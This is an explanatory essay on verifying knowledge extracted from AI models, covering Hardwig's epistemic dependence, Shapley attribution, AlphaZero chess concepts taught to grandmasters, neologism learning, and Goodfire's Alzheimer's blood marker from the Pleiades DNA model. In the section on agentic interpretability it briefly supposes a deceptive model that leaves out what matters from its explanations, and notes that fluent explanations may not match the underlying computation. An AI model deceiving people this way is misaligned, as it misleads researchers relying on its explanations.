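# Checking knowledge drawn from AI models when no single person can verify all of it

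## What it means to check a claim that exceeds any one expert

Researchers have used an AI model called Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, reports that Pleiades relies mainly on the length of the fragments. Earlier research had tied the disease to chemical marks on DNA but not to fragment length, so no specialist could confirm the finding from existing knowledge.

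A finding of this kind is an *extracted claim*, a statement about the world or about a model that people obtain from the model's outputs or internal workings. The *extraction method* is the procedure that produces the claim. Some methods consist of asking a chatbot questions, while others use the numbers that a model computes between input and output. A *concept vector* is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a concept. A *sparse autoencoder*, which Goodfire used on Pleiades, is a second network that rewrites the numbers as a long list of components, only a few of them active at any time, in the hope that people can name each one. The claim and the method need separate checks because a method's track record doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true.

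Some claims exceed one person only because they are long. A careful reader could follow any page of a machine-written analysis, but nobody has time to read every page. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) gives the volume of AI output as one reason why peer reviewers cannot evaluate it properly. More readers help with this problem. Other claims span too many specialities, and dividing the work among experts helps. Judging the claim about fragment length requires knowing how DNA breaks down in a stored tube, how doctors diagnose Alzheimer's, how far a small sample can mislead and how to read a neural network, and one person rarely knows all of this. The hardest claims use a concept that people lack, as when a chess program plays by patterns that grandmasters have no name for. Adding readers or dividing the work doesn't supply the concept, so people must learn it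 or find a test that works without it.

### Knowledge on evidence that no one person holds

Science has long produced claims that take too much work, or draw on too many fields, for one expert to check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), a paper in the philosophy of knowledge, takes as its main example a particle physics article with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. It then split into five regional groups, which measured about 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they needed. One participant told Hardwig that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it.

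Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people. A knows that *m*, and B knows that *n*. C takes *m* from A and knows that *m* implies *o*. D takes *n* from B and *o* from C, and knows that the two together imply *p*. E takes *p* from D. Nobody in the chain holds all the evidence for *p*. If this means that nobody knows *p*, then most of what large research teams produce is not knowledge, which Hardwig finds unattractive. Otherwise, he says, either D and E know *p* "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of five knows *p* although no member does. He thinks the second option may be easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that a knower must understand what it knows.

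E's reasons concern D's competence and honesty, and add nothing to the case for *p* itself. So Hardwig says a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. When the claim originally came from an AI model, there may be no such person.

Philosophers disagree about how much this changes. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that on the usual account, collaborative science needs trust, which is possible only between agents who can be held accountable, and that opaque AI does not fit this account. Ortmann replies in *Of Opaque Oracles* that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, without trust in this demanding sense. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) responds to Ortmann that science also aims at understanding, which a reliable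 oracle does not supply, but grants that reliability may be enough for knowledge. These last two papers therefore differ little on whether to believe a claim. The practical difficulty is in judging single claims. AlphaFold2 makes the same sort of prediction many times, which builds a record of hits and misses, but a single claim about a new blood marker has no such record, so somebody has to check the claim itself.

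### Claims about the world and claims about the model

In the Alzheimer's case, it is easy to confuse the claim that fragment length is a marker of the disease with the claim that the Pleiades model relies on fragment length.

Suppose one clinic drew all the patients' blood and another drew the healthy volunteers' blood, and storage at the first clinic breaks DNA into shorter pieces. A model trained on these samples could rely heavily on fragment length even if length had nothing to do with the disease. Now suppose length does mark the disease, but the model uses only a second measurement that closely follows length. The claim about the world, that length marks the disease, would then be true, but the claim about the model, that it uses length, would be false. Goodfire acknowledges the first possibility among the limitations of its work, noting that length may track real pathology or may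 correlate with something in how the data were produced.

The right extraction method depends on this distinction, and attribution is the clearest example. *Attribution* gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. If a model puts a patient's risk of dying at 30 per cent, and the average is 10 per cent, an attribution method divides the difference of 20 percentage points among the patient's age, blood pressure and other features. A popular method, called Shapley values, comes from game theory. It reveals the patient's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

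This leaves open what to assume about the features still hidden. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two conventions: the *interventional* one fills in hidden features without regard to the known ones, while the *observational* one uses values that usually go with them.

Suppose a model outputs a person's waist measurement and ignores body mass index (BMI). Let both follow a bell curve around an average of 0, with a correlation of 0.8, and take a person who scores 1 on each. Under the interventional convention, waist gets a score of 1 and BMI gets 0. Under the observational convention, learning BMI first raises the expected waist measurement to 0.8, while learning it after the waist measurement adds nothing, so BMI gets the average of 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4. Waist gets the remaining 0.6. BMI's score of 0.4 is wrong as a statement about the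 model, which never uses BMI, but reasonable as a statement about the data, because BMI carries much of the same information as waist. Chen and colleagues found the same thing in survey data on 25,535 people. They left BMI out of a model that predicts death within five years, and observational attribution still gave it credit.

They also tried both conventions on two practical tasks. For loan applicants who want a lower risk score, interventional attribution picked out the features whose change lowered the model's predicted risk fastest. In the second task, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. They could score this experiment only because they had chosen the 40 genes themselves, and no such list exists for a real disease. *All Explanations are Wrong, But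 Many Are Useful* (2026) shows that several models that all predicted well received different attributions, and that a finite set of data could not settle which attributions reflected the truth.

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call the two aims *model audit* and *scientific inference*, and note that they require opposite attitudes. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, while a scientist wants to learn from it, and should do so only after several rounds of audit. Even then, the scientist can use the model to learn about the world only if the best possible predictor could help answer the question. The answer will also have two sources of error, because the actual model falls short of that predictor and because the data used to extract the answer from the model are limited.

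One worked example estimates how pupils' mathematics grades relate to their grades in Portuguese. The estimate is precise between 8 and 17 on a 20-point scale, but there are few pupils outside that range, so the true value there may be far from the estimate. The error bars also depend on the untestable assumption that the learning procedure finds the best predictor on average. Without further assumptions, the result shows an association, not a cause. *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) makes a similar point. Interpretability can show scientists what data a model used, but they need hypotheses and experiments to learn why those data matter, and the pattern may turn out to be a spurious correlation.

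### Splitting, testing and pooling

*Decomposition* means splitting a claim or an argument into smaller statements that people can judge separately. The blood-marker claim could be split into four statements: the laboratory measured fragment lengths correctly, the model's output depends on them, they differ between patients and healthy people, and the difference remains when age and storage are the same. A different specialist can judge each one, but someone must also judge whether the four together imply the original claim. In Hardwig's chain, D does this, and D's knowledge that *n* and *o* imply *p* is as necessary as either premise. Decomposition also helps little if every part still contains the concept that people lack.

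An *independent test* checks a claim using data or an experiment that played no part in producing the claim. Independence matters because a model picks up patterns that fit its training data, so they will fit the same data again whether or not they hold elsewhere. A good test starts from a prediction that could fail, such as that the marker will separate patients from healthy people at another hospital. The tester need not understand why the prediction should hold, so this check is well suited to cases where a concept is missing. New data are not always independent enough, because they can share the original data's flaws. If the second hospital also stores its patients' samples badly, the false marker will pass. For claims about a model, researchers can instead test the extraction method by planting a fact in a model and checking whether the method finds it.

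*Pooling* combines the judgments of several reviewers into one verdict or estimate. If three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they share a textbook and err on the same questions, the majority is no more accurate than one of them. Such *correlated errors* limit how much additional reviewers help. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes science as a network that does not need every check to succeed, because a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. This works only if the later check is able to detect that error.

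### When the person is part of the method

Most extraction methods produce a fixed result, such as a table of attributions, that is the same for every reader. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in which a person learns about a model by talking with it over many turns. In this method, called *agentic interpretability*, the model builds up a picture of what the person knows and misunderstands, and fits its explanations to that picture, roughly as a tutor would. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues hope that people could use it to learn concepts that no human yet has. They also say that it is a poor fit for high-stakes safety work, because a deceptive model could leave out what matters.

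A method that teaches people through conversation with a model is hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of the algorithm, a problem Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Another person, or the same person on another day, asks different questions and gets a different explanation, so researchers struggle to repeat a result or isolate its cause. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer. If the knowledge is beyond the user, they also cannot judge whether the explanation was correct. Kim and colleagues recommend ending the conversation with a summary report, which would at least give other people something fixed to criticise.

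Nobody can inspect a person's understanding directly, so one proposal is to use two proxies. The first applies when researchers can look up how the model applies a concept to any example. Say a model rates answers as good or bad, and a person learns in conversation with it that it gives flowery answers higher ratings. The person then predicts the model's ratings of answers that didn't come up in the conversation, and the score is the share of correct predictions. A high score supports a claim about the model, but it doesn't show whether the concept corresponds to anything in the world or is any good, since flowery answers may be worse. The score can also overstate the person's understanding. Someone who has only noticed a surface feature that usually accompanies the concept will score well unless the test includes examples where one is present without the other.

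The second proxy, for concepts that researchers cannot look up, is performance on an end task, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, goes up. This tests the player against real opponents, but it doesn't show whether the player learned the concept in question. Weeks of work on difficult positions might improve anyone's chess, and a player who did grasp the concept might meet too few positions where it applies for the rating to move. To separate the effect of the concept from that of practice, researchers would want a comparison group that had the same lessons without the concept, which is hard to arrange when every conversation adapts to its learner. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as cheap stand-ins for the human learners during development. This can make the trials repeatable, but a person may still be unable to learn a concept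 that one language model can learn from another.

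## Chess concepts from AlphaZero, taught to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), first released in 2023 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have.

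Researchers extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero, used automatic tests to discard most of them, and tried to teach some of the rest to four of the world's best players. Teaching checks the concepts because players who have learned one from examples should do better on new examples of it.

### Finding a concept vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. It produces a tree of lines of play, from which AlphaZero selects one.

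Schut and colleagues assume that there is usually a reason for the preference. The preferred line might increase something, such as the activity of White's pieces, or avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. They look for this something in the network's activations, the numbers that one layer of the network computes for a position. A concept vector **v** has one entry for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its entry and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The score should be at least as high along the preferred line as along a rejected one, at every step:

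**v** · **z**⁺(t) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(t) for every t up to T

Here **z**⁺(t) denotes the activations after t moves of the preferred line, **z**⁻(t) denotes the same for the rejected line, and T is the length of the line. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This pushes most entries to zero, which fits the authors' definition of a concept as a minimal "unit of knowledge".

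Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (5, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (3, 2, 4) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) passes because it scores the preferred line 5 and the rejected line 3. The vector (0, 0, −1) also passes, with scores of −1 and −4. In a second comparison, the preferred line has values (4, 2, 3) and the rejected one has (1, 2, 2). The first vector passes again, but the second fails because it scores the preferred line −3 and the rejected line −2. More comparisons leave fewer candidate vectors, so the team uses rejected lines that branch off at several depths. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between those may be arbitrary.

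To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers selected positions in its games that two versions of the program would have played differently. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They chose which layers to search by running positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and counting the independent directions that the activations covered. In layer 19 the count was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, and in layer 23 it was 6,544 and 6,771. The measured layers in between showed almost no difference, so the researchers searched layers 19 and 23.

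The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations. Schut and colleagues tested it on known concepts with human labels, and it recovered them from little data. This result supports the extraction method but doesn't validate any particular new vector.

### Filtering the candidates

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the team collected *prototypes*, positions where the vector's inequalities hold. In one prototype, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and press the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board.

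The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full-strength version on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The team trained it to match the stronger version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. They also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes improved more than those trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

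Students who trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students who trained on random positions. Training on prototypes may therefore improve chess play in general, in which case some of the gain on this test did not come from learning the particular concept.

The second filter was for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each vector from directions in human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the first attempt's error minus the second's. A vector passed if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

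A positive novelty score is limited evidence that a concept is new to grandmasters. The score compares AlphaZero's games with a sample of grandmasters' games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could pass. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably biases the comparison in AlphaZero's favour. Schut and colleagues recognise that novelty is partly subjective, because a new concept may be an old one in an unfamiliar setting. The players' reactions are more direct evidence, and the players described some moves as "something new" and "not natural".

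### Teaching four grandmasters

All four participants were current or former world champions, counting the women's and blitz titles, and ranked in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally rated players. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept without help, then saw those puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts, usually four each. The team randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last rounds and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

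| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The last column is calculated from the counts. The published table gives a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15. The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent).

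Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The standard error measures how much an average would vary by chance, and 0.12 looks too small. Eight gains and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with about seven using the published figures. A cruder test considers only whether scores rose or fell. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time.

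The gain may well be real, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" in their abstract and say elsewhere that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

### One concept on the board

One player's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept involving a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice.

In one of the first four puzzles, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural choice that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6 to drive it away. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

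In AlphaZero's line, that pawn matters after White gives up its queen. Black castles, the two sides exchange pieces on d4, and White's queen ends up there. When a black knight moves to g4, White takes it with a pawn, lets Black's bishop capture the queen, and recaptures the bishop. White has given up a queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the final position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and White would be losing if the pawn were still on its starting square.

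In another puzzle, AlphaZero moves White's queen to d2. White then spends several moves rearranging pieces and pawns before pushing the pawn in front of its king to b4, where Black can take it. White makes two more sacrifices and, in the authors' assessment, comes out ahead. Players normally avoid opening lines to their own king. The grandmaster missed this plan too, and after seeing it called the queen move useful but said that playing for the b4 push was "not natural".

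It isn't obvious what these two puzzles have in common, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The method produces a vector and a set of positions but no description, so the wording above comes from their own attempt to interpret the examples. They also measured how the vector relates to known concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing material. Both concepts fit the puzzles, but they would also fit many other chess positions.

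On the four new puzzles, the player found AlphaZero's move twice. If two successes were randomly distributed among the eight puzzles, both would be in the last four about 21 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues only "speculate" from this result that people can learn the concept.

### What agreement with AlphaZero shows

Because AlphaZero's move was the correct answer, the scores measure how often a player agreed with AlphaZero. The rise from 25 to 47 per cent suggests that the players got better at predicting its moves in positions like these. They may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have learned a more general lesson, to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. A grandmaster who has missed 12 puzzles out of 12 and then seen the solutions has good reason to do that. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already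 search for non-obvious moves, which makes the effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. Practice with the format could also have helped, and with four puzzles per concept in each round, some players may have got easier ones the second time.

The study had no control group, which would help to separate these explanations. The test on the student network used training on random positions as a control, and the players could similarly have studied difficult AlphaZero positions chosen without the concept vectors. That comparison would also have tested the vectors, which were used in the human study only to choose the puzzles. A less demanding design was possible because each grandmaster studied different concepts. Each of them could also have solved puzzles, before and after the lessons, for a concept that only another player had studied. Equal gains on both kinds of puzzle would point to a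 general lesson. But every extra puzzle takes a top player a lot of time, and the team chose to use that time to cover more concepts.

The inequalities mean that a vector's score is higher along the lines AlphaZero prefers, but this correlation doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept. Researchers could test this by changing the activations along that vector and seeing whether AlphaZero's choice of move changes. Schut and colleagues list the difficulty of establishing such causal links as a known limitation of concept-based methods.

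The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the concepts are good chess. A player who had carefully studied a weak program would also learn to predict its moves, and a player who found a different but equally strong move would get no credit. The reason to think AlphaZero's moves are good is its record of winning games, which comes from outside the study. That record is excellent evidence about its play as a whole, though it doesn't guarantee every move.

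In chess, though, somebody could check the single move too. They could run many games between two equally strong programs from the position in the first puzzle, half with the bishop on g5 and half with it on e3. If White scores better from g5, that is evidence for AlphaZero's move, even if nobody understands why it works. An independent program could also evaluate the position after the queen sacrifice, with Black's pawn on h6 and with it on its starting square. These tests are easy to run because the rules are fixed and every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, regardless of what anyone thinks of the moves. Players' Elo ratings are based on the same kind of results. Centuries of play also provide a good record of what people already know about chess. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a concept's usefulness is easier to validate there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

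Larger-scale evidence comes from Go, the board game at which DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players have improved since superhuman programs arrived, and credits the programs' unconventional moves. This makes it more plausible that people can learn from such programs, but improvement across a whole community of players can't show that any of them learned a particular concept.

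### Giving machine concepts a name

The grandmasters had to work out each concept from examples, within a fixed time. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero with a language model that could question players about their understanding and design puzzles to suit them. In their example, they name the new concept "super_chess_37" so that the player and the program can talk about it.

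The idea of naming machine concepts comes from Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that existing words encourage researchers to see familiar human concepts in a model. If a model has something close to the human notion of a good answer, a separate word for it reminds people that the two may differ. They prefer new words to long descriptions in ordinary language because descriptions are clumsy to reuse and hard to combine, whereas a word like "house" can become part of "houseboat" and "courthouse".

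Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim use the chess study as their example of concepts that were alien to people but learnable, and they say the teaching succeeded. Schut and colleagues made the weaker claim of a "proof of concept". A name for a concept would not have settled whether the grandmasters had learned it, since two players can use the same word to mean different things.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports the more detailed experiments. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The team added a new word to Gemma, a small Google model, and adjusted only that word's numbers. To teach a word for one-sentence answers, for example, they used questions that ended by asking for that kind of answer, with the new word in place of a description, and paired each question with a one-sentence answer.

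They tested seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, on 100 new questions. A score of 0 per cent meant that the model behaved as usual, and 100 per cent meant that its answers matched the training examples on the relevant measure. The new words averaged 92 per cent. The word for long answers scored lowest, at 36 per cent.

The team then asked the model what each new word meant. To check its descriptions, they replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way, which they call *plug-in evaluation*. Long descriptions averaged 83 per cent, but the results were uneven. The new word for answers that use "like" very often scored 103 per cent, while the model's description of it scored only 32. Even the best single-word synonym for each new word averaged only 39 per cent.

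Some descriptions work on a model but make no sense to a person. When the team asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, the model's list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini, a larger Google model that had never seen the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A later paper, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), also describes them as consistent for the model but hard for people to understand. That paper is about using the method to control models rather than to teach people.

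In this case everyone knew that the word stood for short answers, because the researchers had chosen the training examples. If it had stood for a concept that people don't have, nobody could have told that "lack" was a misleading translation, and the plug-in test would still have counted it as a partial success. The test measures whether a description changes a model's behaviour. To find out whether the description teaches people anything, researchers would have to test people who have read it.

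## A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease read out of a DNA model

Anyone who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can test it by playing the game out from there many times under fixed rules. Testing a claim about a disease requires patients, who are hard to recruit and differ from healthy people in many ways besides the disease.

Goodfire and Prima Mente, the company that built the Pleiades model, published their work on the model in January 2026. The evidence that Pleiades relies on the length of DNA fragments is fairly good. A test on 25 people gives weak support to the claim that fragment length predicts diagnosis in new patients, and there is very little evidence so far that fragment length reflects the biology of Alzheimer's disease.

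### From a blood sample to a prediction

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called *cell-free DNA*, into the blood. Some of the DNA's bases carry a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control which genes a cell uses. The pattern of these tags, called *methylation*, differs between cell types. The length of a fragment depends on how the cell had packed its DNA and how it died. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools, and enzymes tend to cut it between spools. A stretch of 147 base pairs fits around one spool, and the linking piece brings the total to 167.

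Pleiades reads a fragment as a string of tokens, each standing for a base or a methyl group. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes of the model, trained on 1.9 trillion tokens. Goodfire studied the largest, which has 7 billion parameters.

To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente used over 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis. The researchers kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. Pleiades converts each fragment into a list of numbers. A second network combines these lists into one summary per region, combines those into one summary per person, and uses that to predict the diagnosis.

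The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Goodfire says the full model performs comparably to leading protein markers. *BioByte 146*, from the newsletter Decoding Bio, puts the model's AUROC at 0.82. The trade magazine GEN reports an 89 per cent "success rate" for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's together, and 97 per cent with protein markers added, but doesn't define success, so its figures can't be compared with an AUROC.

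### What the model relies on

Goodfire first trained *probes*, small models that predict a known property of a fragment from Pleiades's numbers. The probes predicted length and methylation accurately, and the fragment's place in the genome less accurately. As with AlphaZero's concept vectors, being able to recover a property doesn't show that Pleiades uses it.

To find out what does affect the prediction, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades. They used *gradient attribution*, which estimates how much the prediction would change if one component became slightly stronger or weaker. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all of them correlated strongly with fragment length, although the team had expected methylation to matter most.

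The nine components may all describe one quantity. When the team compressed Pleiades's numbers into three dimensions, the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath explains that a sparse autoencoder tends to cut such a curve into patches. If the curve represented numbers, for example, one component might respond strongly to five and more weakly to four and six. He would prefer to recover the whole curve.

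The team also measured how sharply the curve bends at each length, to see whether biologically important lengths stand out. They report that 167 base pairs stands out, but they describe it as a point of minimum curvature in one place and a peak in another. The shape of the curve is poor evidence until someone resolves this discrepancy.

The attribution result is stronger, but it doesn't separate a fragment's length from its number of methyl groups. A longer fragment has room for more methyl groups, so a component that counted them would also correlate with length. Researchers could test this by shortening fragments in the input, keeping the share of methylated sites constant, and seeing whether the predicted diagnosis changes. Goodfire says in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, a page for prospective customers, that it "ablated the primary signals"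 (removed them) to look for subtler ones, but it gives no figures. Testing the same methods on a model with a planted signal would show how often they identify the wrong property.

### Eleven measurements in place of a network

*Distillation* usually means training a small model to copy the outputs of a large one. Goodfire uses the word more loosely. It took the idea of what to measure and some length thresholds from Pleiades, then built a simple classifier from those measurements.

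The team chose seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments in a certain size range. They calculated each one in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, a lot for 81 people. Even if none were connected with Alzheimer's, about 124 would differ between patients and healthy people by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. So the team drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept only the candidates that their selection procedure picked in at least 90 resamples.

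The final classifier, a *logistic regression*, multiplies each of the eleven remaining measurements by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A reader can see which measurements raised a patient's score and by how much. Resampling only tests whether a measurement is stable within the original group of 81 people. If that group was unusual in some way, most of the resamples would be unusual in the same way.

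The team also replaced each measurement with its rank among the 354 regions in the same person, to reduce differences between batches of samples. Suppose the average fragment length is 170 base pairs in one region, 165 in a second and 160 in a third. If bad storage took ten base pairs off every fragment, the averages would fall to 160, 155 and 150, but their ranks would stay the same.

Because of this precaution, the classifier responds only to regions where fragments are short compared with the same person's other regions, so it would not detect a patient whose fragments were all equally short. Pleiades may well use absolute length, so the classifier's success would support a claim about patients' blood without showing that Pleiades works the same way. Even if the two had identical AUROCs, they might make different mistakes.

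Distillation lets people test the rule without understanding the model. A laboratory could measure the eleven quantities, calculate the score and compare it with each patient's diagnosis without running Pleiades. If the rule worked in enough new patients, it would be useful even if Goodfire had misread the network. The check would still require specialists in DNA and in dementia, but no longer anyone who can interpret a neural network.

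### Prediction in 25 other people

The independent test used 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed from the first mainly in age, method of diagnosis, and possibly effects from how the samples were collected and sequenced. For comparison, Goodfire put two earlier classes of marker through the same selection procedure. One uses methylation patterns, and the other, *cell type deconvolution*, uses methylation to estimate which cells the DNA fragments came from, since a disease that kills neurons should release more neuronal DNA.

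| Measurements in the classifier | AUROC in the 25 people | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the interval is wide, including values that would make the marker nearly useless and values that would make it excellent. If 12 of the 25 were patients, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. That is more than the 0.06 gained by adding the other two kinds of measurement, so the data can't show whether the combination is better.

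Goodfire's claim that fragment length generalises better than earlier markers is also uncertain. The published intervals suggest that the 0.23 gap between 0.78 and 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.16 if the two classifiers' errors are independent, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors above zero. But both classifiers were tested on the same 25 people, so their errors may partly cancel, and comparing their results person by person could give a clearer answer.

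The comparison also used Goodfire's own versions of the earlier markers, built from the 81 people. *Artificial Intelligence and Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiling* (Bahado-Singh, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2022) reported AUROCs of 0.949 to 0.998 for methylation in cell-free DNA, using what it calls an independent test group. Goodfire didn't run those classifiers, so its 0.55 doesn't refute that result, but it is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere. *MethConvTransformer* (Qu, Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that a methylation model trained on brain and other tissues held up in an independent cohort, so methylation may carry a signal that transfers to new cohorts when researchers have more data.

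Newer evidence also supports the cell-type approach. Renew Biotechnologies (2026), which is developing a test of this kind, announced a peer-reviewed study of 137 blood samples in which AUROCs exceeded 0.85. The samples came from people with Alzheimer's, mild cognitive impairment, Parkinson's or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and from healthy people, so each comparison used few samples.

Circular Genomics (2026) says that it validated its own RNA-based Alzheimer's markers in nearly 2,400 people from three cohorts, a much larger sample than Goodfire's. In one of those cohorts, the protein marker p-tau217, which it calls the current clinical standard, had an AUROC of 0.877. This company has a product to sell too, and its AUROCs are hard to compare with Goodfire's because the groups of people differed.

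### Rival explanations

A *confounder* is a third factor linked to both the diagnosis and the measurement, like poor storage in the earlier example of two clinics. Even established markers change for reasons other than the disease. In *A new blood test may predict Alzheimer's risk* (LaMotte, 2026), the Alzheimer's researcher Richard Isaacson says that a cold or poor kidney function can skew a p-tau217 result.

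Age is an obvious candidate explanation. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) states that ageing confounds nearly every clinical variable in Alzheimer's research. The paper interprets a model of brain scans with a sparse autoencoder and checks which associations between the autoencoder's components and clinical variables remain after removing the effect of age. Goodfire and Prima Mente instead chose patients and healthy people of similar age and sex for the group of 81, so learning signs of age would have helped a classifier little. This makes age an unlikely explanation, but the study doesn't rule it out completely, because some of the eleven measurements may still track age by accident and Goodfire describes this matching only for the 81.

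Sample handling is harder to dismiss. The ranking step protects against damage that shortens DNA equally everywhere, but not against storage damage that affects some regions more than others, which is plausible because enzymes reach loosely packed DNA more easily. The second cohort adds some protection, unless both studies shared the same fault, such as drawing patients' blood in a hospital and volunteers' blood somewhere else. Goodfire doesn't report comparing storage times or collection procedures between patients and volunteers.

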